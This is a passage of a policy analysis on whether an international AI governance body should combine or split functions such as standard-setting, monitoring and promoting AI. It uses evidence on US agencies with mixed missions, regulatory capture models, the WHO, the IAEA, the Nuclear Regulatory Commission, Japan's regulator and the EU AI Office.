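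The measure has to be a good one, because if the body counted only how many countries met the standard, it could improve its results by making the standard easier. Adding more measures may not help. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* uses computer simulations of organisations with several goals, and finds that having many weakly related measures can leave even simple organisations unable to find changes that improve every measure.

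Two jobs can conflict even when they deal with the same companies. If one department helps a developer sell its models abroad and another tries to keep unsafe models off the market, a sale that the first department counts as a success may be a failure for the second.

### Do agencies with several jobs perform worse?

Carrigan tested the theory on 144 US federal agencies. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office scored government programmes from 0 to 100 on how well they achieved their goals. Carrigan averaged the scores of each agency's programmes, giving more weight to those with more funding, and compared three kinds of agency.

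| Kind of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only non-regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.2 |
| Only regulatory programmes | 11 | 63.3 |
| Both | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies without this mixture averaged 56.9, about 9 points more than those with it. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for funding and for how liberal or conservative each agency was. It was about the same when he instead compared agencies within the same government department. (The political adjustment matters because the Bush administration's budget office gave conservative agencies noticeably higher scores.)

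This supports the general idea of mission conflict, but not the usual account, in which a regulator neglects safety to concentrate on its other job. In the mixed agencies, regulatory programmes scored 49.0 on average and the others 48.2, so both were about equally weak. Some agencies may have neglected regulation while others neglected their other work, which the averages would not show. The scores may also miss the kind of neglect that Holmstrom and Milgrom worry about, since officials could only score results they could see.

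Confusion among staff seems to be part of the explanation. About 29% of employees in the mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. But most of the gap in performance remained after Carrigan took this into account. Having several kinds of programme was not enough to explain the gap either. Of the six other types he examined, such as research and loans, only services that federal employees provide directly went with significantly lower scores when combined with different work.

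His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), gives a more specific explanation. Agencies with more programmes did worse largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same targets at once. This fits the developer example above and suggests that designers should worry less about how many jobs a body has than about what those jobs require it to do to the same company or state.

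Another possibility is that the mixed agencies were weak to begin with. Carrigan argues that any effect of poor performance on an agency's structure would make his estimate too small, because if governments break up agencies that perform badly, the mixed agencies that survive should be better than average. But governments might also give extra jobs to agencies that are already weak, perhaps because those agencies lack the political support to refuse. His argument does not rule this out, and he has no data on the same agencies before and after they gained a job.

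Politics might also explain both why an agency has several jobs and why it performs poorly. Carrigan discusses the view that legislators sometimes design inefficient agencies on purpose because these are easier to control, and the view that they assign jobs carelessly because voters pay little attention. In either case, taking a job away might do little to improve an agency's performance. The 9.5-point difference is better evidence that agencies with several jobs tend to struggle than that splitting one would raise its score by that much.

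### The Minerals Management Service

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig spilled several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The rig's regulator was the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior. It regulated the safety of offshore drilling, leased areas of seabed to oil companies, and collected the government's share of the revenue. More drilling meant more revenue, and critics said this explained why the safety rules were weak. Within about a month, the department announced that it would split the Service into three bodies.

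Carrigan's research supports only part of that explanation. The department had created the Service in 1982 because of failures at two older agencies, one of which had neglected revenue collection while regulating drilling. The designers therefore kept the revenue staff well apart from the safety staff. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's review of the book based on his dissertation, the two missions did operate independently, as intended. The main drawback of the separation was poor coordination, which hurt revenue collection most.

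The two older agencies had also failed to coordinate leasing with oversight of drilling, however, so the new Service put these jobs close together. Carrigan found that safety could lose out under this arrangement, which he attributes to political and public pressure for more drilling during the Service's last fifteen years. But the review adds that the pressure was effective largely because safety staff worked so closely with the people who leased the seabed.

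The case is useful because one organisation contained both arrangements. Safety was protected from the revenue mission, which was kept separate within the organisation, but not from the leasing mission, with which it had close contact. But this is only one case, and it cannot show whether an independent safety agency would have stood up to the same politicians.

### Does splitting remove the conflict?

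Splitting a body can remove some of the mechanisms above. A separate monitor does not have to criticise its own director's standard, and a separate risk team cannot lose its staff to the department that publishes more. But splitting the body does not resolve disagreement about how much safety to give up for more oil, or for faster access to AI. Somebody still has to decide that, and the two new agencies may argue about it in public, which can be an improvement if one side used to be overruled in private.

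Splitting can also be impractical. Biber calls it "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining and recreation on the same land. They would need constant coordination, and a new agency set up to coordinate them would inherit the original conflict. As an alternative to splitting an agency, he suggests having another agency check its work. The second agency might only comment on decisions, or it might have the power to block them, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service sometimes can when a project threatens an endangered species. The power to block decisions is more likely to protect the neglected goal, but it can lead to a lot of litigation.

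Lee (2019) similarly argues that giving every agency one core mission has significant costs. If the agency chooses which job comes first, it may attend to the rest only selectively. If the legislature divides the jobs among agencies in advance, it has to decide where each new responsibility belongs.

Using Carrigan's mathematical model, *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) finds that combining competing missions can be better than separating them when the tasks need coordination. It also finds that coordination matters more when confusion about goals does more damage, so the missions that conflict most are not necessarily the best ones to separate. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) accordingly concludes that a regulator should sometimes keep a competing job, even though regulators with competing jobs perform worse on average.

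According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Carrigan also describes a costly cycle in which governments merge agencies to improve coordination, split them after one mission appears to undermine another, and may merge them again once poor coordination becomes obvious. The Minerals Management Service went through the first two stages in under thirty years. In an interview about the book, Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), he says governments need to resist reorganising an agency after a disaster. Disasters draw attention to the recent failure, while the drawbacks of the remedy may take years to appear.

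Disputes between separate bodies may be harder to settle internationally. The three agencies that replaced the Minerals Management Service all belonged to the Department of the Interior, so one official could settle their disputes. Two separate international AI bodies would probably have no shared superior, so their member states would have to resolve any dispute, and those states might disagree for the same reasons as the bodies.

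## Is one broad body easier to capture and to attack politically?

An international AI body would face pressure from companies that want lenient treatment and governments that dislike its findings, in addition to any conflicts between its own functions. These companies and governments may try to capture the body, and may attack it if they fail or think a rival has succeeded.

### Why two regulators can be harder to corrupt than one

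*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) argues that dividing oversight among several regulators can protect against capture, because each then has less room to make deals with the company they regulate. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) gives a simpler version, in which a monopoly has low costs but wants the government to think they are high so that it will be paid more. A regulator who discovers the truth can report it, or hide it in return for a favour. To keep the regulator honest, the government must make reporting at least as rewarding as the favour.

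The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that is hiding a dangerous flaw. Suppose that secrecy is worth 100 to the developer, and that a favour loses half its value on the way to the official, because bribes and promises of jobs are awkward to arrange. There are two ways to find proof of the flaw, testing the model and inspecting the company's records, and each succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the other. (These figures are invented.)

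If one body does both the testing and the inspecting, it finds proof 84% of the time. It could then sell its silence for a favour worth 50, so the government must offer a reward of 50 for reporting, which costs 42 on average. If separate bodies do the two jobs, an official who finds proof does not know whether the other body has it too. There is a 60% chance that it does, in which case the developer has no reason to pay for silence. The favour is therefore worth only 20 on average (40% of 50), so a reward of 20 is enough. Each body earns this reward 60% of the time, for an expected total of 24.

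| Arrangement (invented figures) | Expected cost of keeping officials honest |
|---|---|
| One body tests and inspects | 42 |
| Two bodies, each reporting before it knows what the other found | 24 |
| Two bodies that compare notes before reporting | 42 |

More generally, let p₁₁ be the chance that both bodies find proof, p₁₂ the chance that only the first does, and p₂₁ the chance that only the second does. Let R be the value of secrecy to the company, and k the share of a favour's value that reaches the official. The expected cost is k(p₁₁ + p₁₂ + p₂₁)R with one body and k(p₁₂ + p₂₁)R with two, so separation saves kp₁₁R.

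For honest officials k is zero, because no favour would tempt them, so separation saves nothing. The government would still have to pay for a second body and accept poorer coordination, so one body would probably do better if everyone were honest.

### Does the result apply to functions?

In this version of the model, the whole saving comes from cases where both bodies find proof. This might happen with evaluation and monitoring, since a tester and an inspector could both notice that a safeguard does not work. A body that runs training courses would rarely find such proof, so separating it from the monitor would do little to prevent this kind of capture.

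The third row of the table shows a problem with the sharing agreements that might otherwise give separate bodies most of the benefits of a merger. If officials in each body know the other's findings before approaching the company, they can coordinate their demands, and the advantage of separation disappears. As a compromise, each body could file its findings with the member states before discussing them with the other body.

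Laffont says the major weakness of such arguments is that they assume separate regulators will not collude. He also mentions an argument that specialised regulators are easier to capture. An AI testing body might be vulnerable in this way, since it would deal with the same few companies every week, hire people from them and perhaps depend on them for money. He concludes that the capture arguments for separating functions are ambiguous, while a shortage of skilled staff favours combining them. His advice was for developing countries, in a paper he called "very preliminary", but AI bodies are short of skilled staff too.

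Fiocco and Scarpa, in *The regulation of interdependent markets*, reach a similarly mixed result for two monopolies whose products can replace each other, such as rail and road travel. If the regulators know the companies' costs, a single regulator does better, because separate ones ignore the effects of their decisions on the other market. If the companies can hide their costs and lobby, separate regulators can do better, because a single regulator that favours one company will cut back the other, which leads both to lobby too much.

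This model divides regulators by market, so it offers little direct evidence about separating standards from monitoring. But Fiocco and Scarpa add that a single agency could achieve the same result with two divisions that each look after one market and do not cooperate. Internal separation might therefore provide some of the protection that separate bodies do, if the director lets the divisions disagree.

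### One target or several

Cihon and colleagues argue that a central institution gives lobbyists a single place to apply pressure, which may make lobbying cheaper. They cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, during the 2009 swine flu pandemic as evidence that no institution is immune to capture. Fiocco and Scarpa modelled this kind of saving in an earlier version of their paper. They assumed that two companies with the same regulator could lobby it together for less than twice the price of lobbying alone.

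However, Cihon and colleagues also point out that powerful actors can send people to every forum, while weaker ones cannot. Attending many meetings can be too expensive for poorer states and charities, but a leading AI company could easily afford it and might face no opposition in some forums. Splitting a body could therefore raise the cost of lobbying for everyone and still leave the company with more influence than before. Funding poorer participants would reduce this problem, but someone would have to provide the money in every forum.

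It also matters whether a company has to win over all the bodies or just one. Laffont, drawing on work by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares a system in which two officials must both approve a project with one in which either can. He is interested in honest mistakes, but the same arithmetic applies to capture. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of capturing any one body, and its chances with each are independent. If it needs approval from two bodies, it captures both 4% of the time. If approval from either is enough, it succeeds 36% of the time, which is more often than if there were only one body.

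Requiring both bodies to approve a model means that more safe models are blocked. If each body independently rejects 20% of safe models, together they block 36%. Laffont concludes that requiring both approvals is better when bad projects are common and mistakes are very harmful, and many people fear that both are true of frontier AI.

Separate international bodies can end up closer to a system in which approval from either one is enough, because states and companies can choose the friendliest. Cihon and colleagues call this forum shopping, and describe how developed countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from a UN trade conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing countries. In AI, they noticed that leading companies had joined an OECD expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the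 same priority. Forum shopping is mainly a danger when several bodies do the same job, since a company cannot avoid one body's inspection by going to another that only offers training.

### When one body fails

Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central institution would be brittle. The stability that makes it powerful can stop it from adapting, and its power makes capture more harmful. If a flagship institution failed publicly, governments might lose confidence in later, better proposals. If it survived but achieved little, it could block a better one. They suggest limiting these risks with regular renegotiation, modules that states can add over time, or clauses that end an arrangement on a set date.

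Laffont argues that if governments chose decision-makers at random, one would do as well on average as several, but the results would vary more. Governments do not choose at random, and one very good decision-maker may be better than several ordinary ones. Relying on one is most likely to work when governments know in advance what problems the decision-maker will face, which they mostly do not with frontier AI.

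Cihon and colleagues point out that a decentralised system would fail as badly as a centralised one only if all its institutions broke down at the same time. This is a stronger argument for separating bodies by issue than by function. A body for autonomous weapons can carry on if the body for self-driving cars collapses, but a monitor cannot check compliance with a standard that nobody has written. Separating functions may stop a company that has captured the standard-setter from also controlling the monitor's staff, but the monitor would still be checking companies against a bad standard.

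### The United States and the World Health Organization

A powerful member can also leave. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO. *Executive Order 14155* (2025) lists the WHO's "mishandling of the COVID–19 pandemic" and other health crises as his first reason. He also complained that the WHO had not reformed, could not show independence from its member states' political influence, and demanded unfair payments from the United States. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

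The main quarrel was therefore about emergency response, along with a suspicion that other states had captured the organisation, but the withdrawal affected nearly everything the WHO does. During the notice year, the United States stopped funding the WHO and withdrew all its personnel, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). It had been responsible for 22% of the WHO's assessed dues (membership fees), according to *Trump to Withdraw US From World Health Organization* (2025) by AABB, an association for blood banking and transfusion medicine. In its response, the WHO (2026) listed work to which the United States had contributed, including the eradication of smallpox and progress against polio, HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Much of this work has little to do with how the WHO handled COVID-19.

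The order also affected rule-making by directing the Secretary of State to stop negotiating the WHO Pandemic Agreement and related amendments, according to a law firm's summary (Van Ness Feldman, *Executive Order*, 2025). When the withdrawal was complete, Rubio and Kennedy described the United States as "freeing itself from its constraints" (*Joint Statement*, 2026). This suggests they objected to obligations as well as to past mistakes.

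The effect on shared data is harder to measure. AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reports that the United States began moving activities it had carried out with the WHO into direct arrangements with other countries. If those partners share information about outbreaks mainly with each other, the remaining WHO members may learn of some outbreaks later.

Narrower bodies might have protected the functions that were not part of the quarrel, but the United States would probably still have left a body responsible for emergency work, the function that caused the quarrel. The direct arrangements suggest that the United States still valued some of the work. If a separate organisation with its own members and budget had run the polio or influenza programmes, the United States could have stayed in it while leaving the emergency body. It might still have left both, because complaints about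 political influence and unfair payments could apply to any body with similar members and a similar way of dividing the costs.

Separating functions within one organisation would have helped less, because a state that leaves an organisation leaves all its departments. It could help if the rules let a former member keep funding one programme and exchanging data with it.

### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

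In June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states, found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the rules that let inspectors check that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the finding came years after the violations. Israel attacked Iran the day after the finding, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The president put the law into force on 2 July, and a team of inspectors left the country two days later. Iranian officials said that the Board's resolution had given the attackers a pretext, and they criticised the IAEA for not condemning the attacks.

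Anger about one of the WHO's functions damaged others, but in Iran's case the dispute was about monitoring and its consequences, and monitoring suffered most. Taking away the IAEA's job of promoting nuclear technology would not have made the finding more welcome or stopped the attacks, so an agency that only inspected would probably have lost access too.

The crisis may have had more to do with politics than with the IAEA's design. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, supports an international inspection body for AI but argues that it would not be enough to prevent crises. He notes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet Iran was still bombed. He thinks the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran could plausibly have prevented the crisis if it had survived. If he is right, the better protection was a political agreement about what Iran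 could do, with inspectors to check it.

A different kind of separation, in which inspectors reported the facts and another organisation judged them, might have helped slightly by weakening Iran's case for blaming the inspectors. But Israel and the United States could have cited the inspectors' report just as easily as the resolution, and Iran could still have closed its sites.

### States that never join

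A body can face political opposition before it exists, because states may refuse to join one that seems too powerful. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between attracting many members and imposing strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew. Cihon and colleagues suggest that major powers may accept parts of a package that they would reject as a whole.

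The United States has openly objected to global governance of AI. The UN Security Council held its first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He had told the Council much the same a year earlier, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. The meeting was a briefing, not a vote on a new agency, so the speech does not show which designs the United States would accept.

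The word "drift" suggests a worry about what a modest arrangement might become. If so, starting with a narrow body may not reassure the United States, especially if a majority of members could add functions later. A treaty could require every member's consent before the body took on a new function. This would make the body less threatening but slower to change, which brings back the problem of brittleness.

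Some evidence suggests that narrow agreements are easier to reach. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents as one of that week's developments. At the Council meeting, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). But he also proposed systems for evaluating frontier AI and verifying what states do, which would probably be harder to agree on.

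Political opposition to a body may depend more on which functions it has than on how many. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, rejected a global framework for governing AI and offered partnerships among free-market economies instead. He said that governments should see the technology mainly as an opportunity. Someone with this view might accept a body that did research, ran training courses and spread access to AI, but refuse one that only did enforcement, because enforcement is much more intrusive. Putting enforcement in a separate agreement and leaving the other functions together may be enough to keep a reluctant state involved.

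### Reasons to stay

A broad body can also be harder to leave. If the same organisation inspects a state and gives it computing power, the state may put up with the inspections to keep the computing power. The IAEA works partly on this principle. Rost notes that states accept inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology, and says this model has held for more than five decades, even though the treaty behind it lets a state withdraw with 90 days' notice, as North Korea showed in 2003.

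Suppose, using invented figures, a state values shared computing power at 30 and puts the burden of inspections at 20, counting money, lost secrecy and hurt pride. It would leave a body that only inspected, but stay in one that also shared computing power. A state with plenty of its own chips might value the shared computing power at only 5, so it would leave the combined body, taking any chips it had contributed.

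This is a serious limitation for AI, because the states whose frontier models most need monitoring are likely to need shared computing power least. The WHO's wide range of work did not keep the United States, a founding member, from leaving. A body could offer powerful states other benefits, such as reliable information about what their rivals are building. But that information comes from monitoring itself, so it is not a reason to add other functions.

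Benefits can also keep a state in an organisation without making it cooperate. In 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors but did not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For benefits to encourage cooperation, an AI body would have to withhold them from members that refused inspection. Its access programme would then become part of enforcement, and a country's universities and hospitals could lose computing power because their government refused inspection.

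## Can one agency both promote AI and police it?

The most disputed combination of functions is promotion and monitoring, and most of the dispute is about the IAEA. The IAEA, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects them to check that they are not using it for weapons. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" are usually thinking of its inspections, but Hibbs (2017), in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, describes the help with nuclear technology as the main reason most members belong.

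### Two objectives in one statute

Article II of the IAEA's Statute gives the Agency two objectives. One is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The other is to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose.

The second objective covers only assistance that the Agency provides, requests or supervises, though the Statute also lets the Agency inspect other nuclear activities if the states concerned ask it to. Inspection therefore began as a condition of promotion. A state that wants help with a reactor must agree not to use the help for military purposes and to accept inspectors. If the inspectors find a violation, they tell the Director General, who informs the Board of Governors. The Board asks the state to correct the violation and reports it to all members and the UN. If the state still does not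 comply, the Board can cut off the assistance and ask for materials and equipment back.

This is one of the few penalties the Agency can impose on its own. A review by the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) points out that the Agency has no authority to punish violators and cannot stop a state determined to build weapons.

The Statute also requires the inspectors to check the Agency's own operations. This is a form of self-review, since the inspectors report to the Director General, who runs those operations.

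### How the IAEA divides its staff and money

The IAEA has separate departments for safeguards and for technical cooperation, its name for assistance to member states. Both answer to the Director General and the Board. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) divides the 2026 operating budget as follows.

| Work | Millions of euros | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification, mainly safeguards | 171.4 | 39% |
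| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 | 11% |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 48.5 | 11% |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 10% |
| Managing technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 22% |

The Agency expected another €129.1 million for the assistance projects themselves. These depend mostly on voluntary contributions, while members have to pay for safeguards through their dues. The IAEA calculates the safeguards part of each member's dues separately, which probably makes it harder to shift money between the two jobs.

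The two budgets are still linked politically. According to Hibbs, countries with and without advanced nuclear technology agreed that funding for safeguards and assistance should grow together, which some participants saw as a cynical compromise. Governments that wanted more inspections therefore had to pay for more assistance too. Between 1970 and 1994, yearly spending on safeguards rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million, and the assistance fund rose from about $5 million to about $50 million.

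Even when dues are compulsory, members may not pay them on time. In June 2026 the EU said it was deeply concerned that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August and that more than half the members had not yet paid (EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026)). An agency that only inspected would also depend on its members paying on time, so the shortage is a weak argument for splitting the IAEA.

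### Would there have been inspectors without the help?

In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union donate nuclear material to an agency that would supply it for civilian use. His speech did not mention safeguards such as inspections, according to *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport, 2022). Negotiators saw the need for them once they considered that states might divert the material to weapons. Developing countries suspected that the great powers wanted inspections to keep the technology to themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency hired its first inspector two years after it was founded and carried out its first inspection in 1962.

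In *Inspectors for Peace*, the University of Vienna historian Elisabeth Roehrlich argues that the International Atomic Energy Agency needed both to assist countries with nuclear technology and to apply safeguards (discussed in Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024, *Roundtable Review 15-24*). Assistance was the Agency's "selling point" because it promised access to a technology many governments thought was key to the future. It attracted a large and varied membership, so the Agency could apply safeguards in more countries. It also gave scientists and diplomats from rival states a reason to keep meeting during the Cold War.

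For its first decade the IAEA was mainly a scientific and technical organisation, according to the Wilson Center's summary of the book *Inspectors for Peace*. Its inspection role grew after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The treaty commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. The usual account is that these states agreed to this partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology.

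Akira Kurosaki, a reviewer in the roundtable, asks whether the Agency would have lost its importance if it had restricted access to nuclear technology. Roehrlich replies that this is mostly an academic question, because the Statute requires both sharing and control, and the Agency had to keep the trust of members who valued one more than the other. She also says she did not try to measure whether the Agency stopped states from getting nuclear weapons. Her history is therefore good evidence that assistance helped the Agency gain members and survive, but it does not show how well the inspections worked.

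The Agency's experience with reactor safety suggests that assistance alone was not enough to secure compulsory inspections. Hibbs writes that people originally expected the IAEA to check compliance with its safety standards as well. It gave up this aim in the 1970s because no treaty obliged states to cooperate. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, powerful states defeated a proposal that countries commit to hosting safety reviews. The Agency had the same members and offered the same kinds of assistance in both areas, but it got compulsory inspections only where a treaty required them. An AI agency might spend decades promoting the technology without gaining the right to inspect.

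### Does promotion spread the danger?

Critics say that promotion spreads the knowledge and equipment that inspectors then have to watch. Davenport describes how India, Iraq and North Korea showed that determined states could exploit the system by using civilian nuclear programmes for weapons.

Two statistical studies lend some support to this criticism. Both are cited in Law and Ho's *Can a dual mandate be a model* (2023), which considers what the IAEA's two missions can teach about governing AI. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries with civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found a similar link for IAEA assistance with the nuclear fuel cycle. The fuel cycle covers making reactor fuel and dealing with it after use, and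 some of the same techniques can produce material for a bomb.

A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, so the assistance may partly reflect its intentions rather than cause them. This is hard to rule out statistically because governments hide such intentions. The agreements Fuhrmann studied are also between governments, which could keep making them even if the IAEA stopped promoting nuclear technology.

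The kind of assistance also matters, because the IAEA can promote cancer treatment without teaching anyone to enrich uranium. In its 2026 budget, human health gets €35.2 million of the €129.1 million for assistance projects, more than a quarter. The fuel cycle and nuclear waste get only about €3.1 million, or roughly 2%.

Another criticism is that an agency that promotes a technology will inspect it too gently. The evidence for this is weaker. In the 2000s, Iran wanted IAEA assistance for its reactor at Arak even though the Agency had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The Agency's two jobs conflicted here, but its Board left the project out of the assistance it approved in 2006. Hibbs also recalls an official from an East African country who arrived at an IAEA seminar hoping to have a nuclear power plant in ten years and left thinking it would take thirty. This is only one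 anecdote, but it does not suggest that the staff were trying to sell reactors.

IAEA safeguards were weak for decades, and inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, treat Iraq as the exception in an otherwise very successful record. Roehrlich says that the IAEA knew about the weaknesses but that member states lacked the will to fix them before the late 1990s. If she is right, a separate inspectorate would have faced much the same problem, because it would have answered to the same states.

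### Two national regulators that governments split

Some national governments have assigned promotion and safety to different bodies. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage the nuclear power industry and also license its reactors. By the early 1970s, critics accused it of playing down safety problems, including doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress voted to abolish it in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

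The split freed the regulator from responsibility for the industry's growth, but it did not immediately change how the staff thought. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. US plants became safer in the following decades, but training and equipment also improved and the industry set up its own inspections, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the split.

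A regulator with no interest in promoting a technology may also pay too little attention to its benefits. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit civilian nuclear energy. This was a small step back towards the old dual mandate.

Japan's nuclear safety agency used to be part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster, a parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The government also limited when the Authority's staff could transfer back to ministries that promoted nuclear power, since officials who expect to return to such a ministry might not want to annoy it.

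The new regulator has been willing to disappoint the industry. In 2013 it introduced stricter standards that applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures. In 2024 it rejected a reactor restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because there might be an active fault under the reactor.

These decisions suggest that independence improved, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two jobs. Both splits, like that of the Minerals Management Service, followed a loss of public confidence, when much else was changing too. In Japan, public opinion had turned against nuclear power and the law had become stricter. A reformed safety agency inside the old ministry might also have refused some restarts, though probably fewer.

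Serious accidents are too rare for the accident record to settle the question either. To use hypothetical figures, suppose a country has 50 reactors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, and splitting the regulator halves this risk. The chance of ten years without a serious accident would be about 61% without the split and 78% with it. After ten years without one, someone who initially thought the split was equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing should be only about 56% confident that it had worked.

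Unlike the IAEA, regulators in the United States and Japan can force the owner of a reactor to accept inspectors, so they don't have to offer anything in return. Their experience supports separating promotion from safety where a government has this power, but it doesn't show whether an international agency could attract members without promotion.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is in some ways closer to the old Atomic Energy Commission than to the IAEA. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and both promotes AI and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its promotional work includes encouraging businesses and public services to adopt AI and helping European start-ups use publicly funded supercomputers.

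The Commission, working through the Office, can demand documents from developers, test their models, and require them to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. Under the AI Act, it could use these powers and impose fines from 2 August 2026. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so in late 2026 the Office's powers do not yet apply fully to some older models.

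Different units do the promotional and enforcement work, but they belong to the same part of the Commission, so the internal separation is fairly loose. Conflict is most likely when both jobs concern the same company. For example, the Office might help a European start-up train a model on a public supercomputer and then have to investigate that model. Carrigan's later research associates poor performance with agencies that have to support and restrain the same targets. The risk is probably smaller for the large American developers, because the Office has less reason to want them to grow.

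Four months is too short to judge whether promotion has weakened enforcement. But the EU does not need promotion to get developers to accept oversight, since the AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The main reason for keeping the two jobs together is therefore shared expertise. The EU could keep much of this benefit by putting enforcement under a different director and lending technical staff from one side to the other, with a rule that nobody investigates a company they have recently supported.

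### Access to AI as a reward

An international AI body would have to persuade states to join, and Ho and colleagues speculate that offering access to advanced AI could help. States might get AI models or computing power only if they took part in a system of rules, for example by agreeing to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. Suppliers would have some leverage because a few countries dominate cloud computing and advanced chip production.

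Others have proposed similar bargains. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by Sophia Hatz, describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", under which participating countries would regulate frontier AI domestically, share its benefits, and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that do not participate. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposes a roadmap linking governance to equitable access.

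Separate agencies could carry out these bargains. In Ho and colleagues' four-part design, the Frontier AI Collaborative would supply the technology and the Advanced AI Governance Organization would check compliance. A treaty could link them by requiring the Collaborative to suspend a state's access if the Governance Organization found a serious violation. The Collaborative might resist, because its success would depend on how many countries it served. The treaty should therefore make the suspension automatic, or leave the decision to the member states.

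Choosing what to offer would be harder, because a model powerful enough to be a worthwhile reward may also be dangerous. Ho and colleagues want the Collaborative to help defend against dangerous AI, for example by finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but they warn that a system capable of this could also be exceptionally easy to misuse. They suggest excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or requiring states to join the system of rules before they get access.

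The IAEA can try to recover the equipment it supplies, but once a state has copied a model's weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), nobody can reliably recover them. If states instead use the model through the Collaborative's computers, the Collaborative can watch for misuse and end their access. This is safer, though users can sometimes imitate a model by studying its answers, and a government that fears losing access will value this arrangement less.

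The IAEA can also keep most of its assistance away from the techniques closest to weapons. This is harder with a general-purpose model, because the knowledge of biology that makes it useful to a hospital may also help someone make a pathogen. The Collaborative could instead offer narrower medical tools, training courses, or computing power for approved projects. These rewards would be safer, but some states might not accept inspections in exchange for them.

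Bayer (2025) suggests avoiding this problem by giving an international AI organisation a narrow mandate that covers only frontier risks. Bayer hopes that states will agree more easily if they treat these risks as a shared security problem, separate from innovation and competitiveness. A narrow mandate would keep the organisation from spreading dangerous systems, but countries without frontier AI would have less reason to join unless they were worried about the risks.

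### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" emphasise the differences between the two technologies. Software is harder to track than nuclear material, AI develops faster than international institutions usually respond, and private companies do much of the work. Several also say there is less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, although this difference may have narrowed since the UN's Scientific Panel warned in 2026 of catastrophic damage. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Law and Ho are among those who stress the difficulty of monitoring AI.

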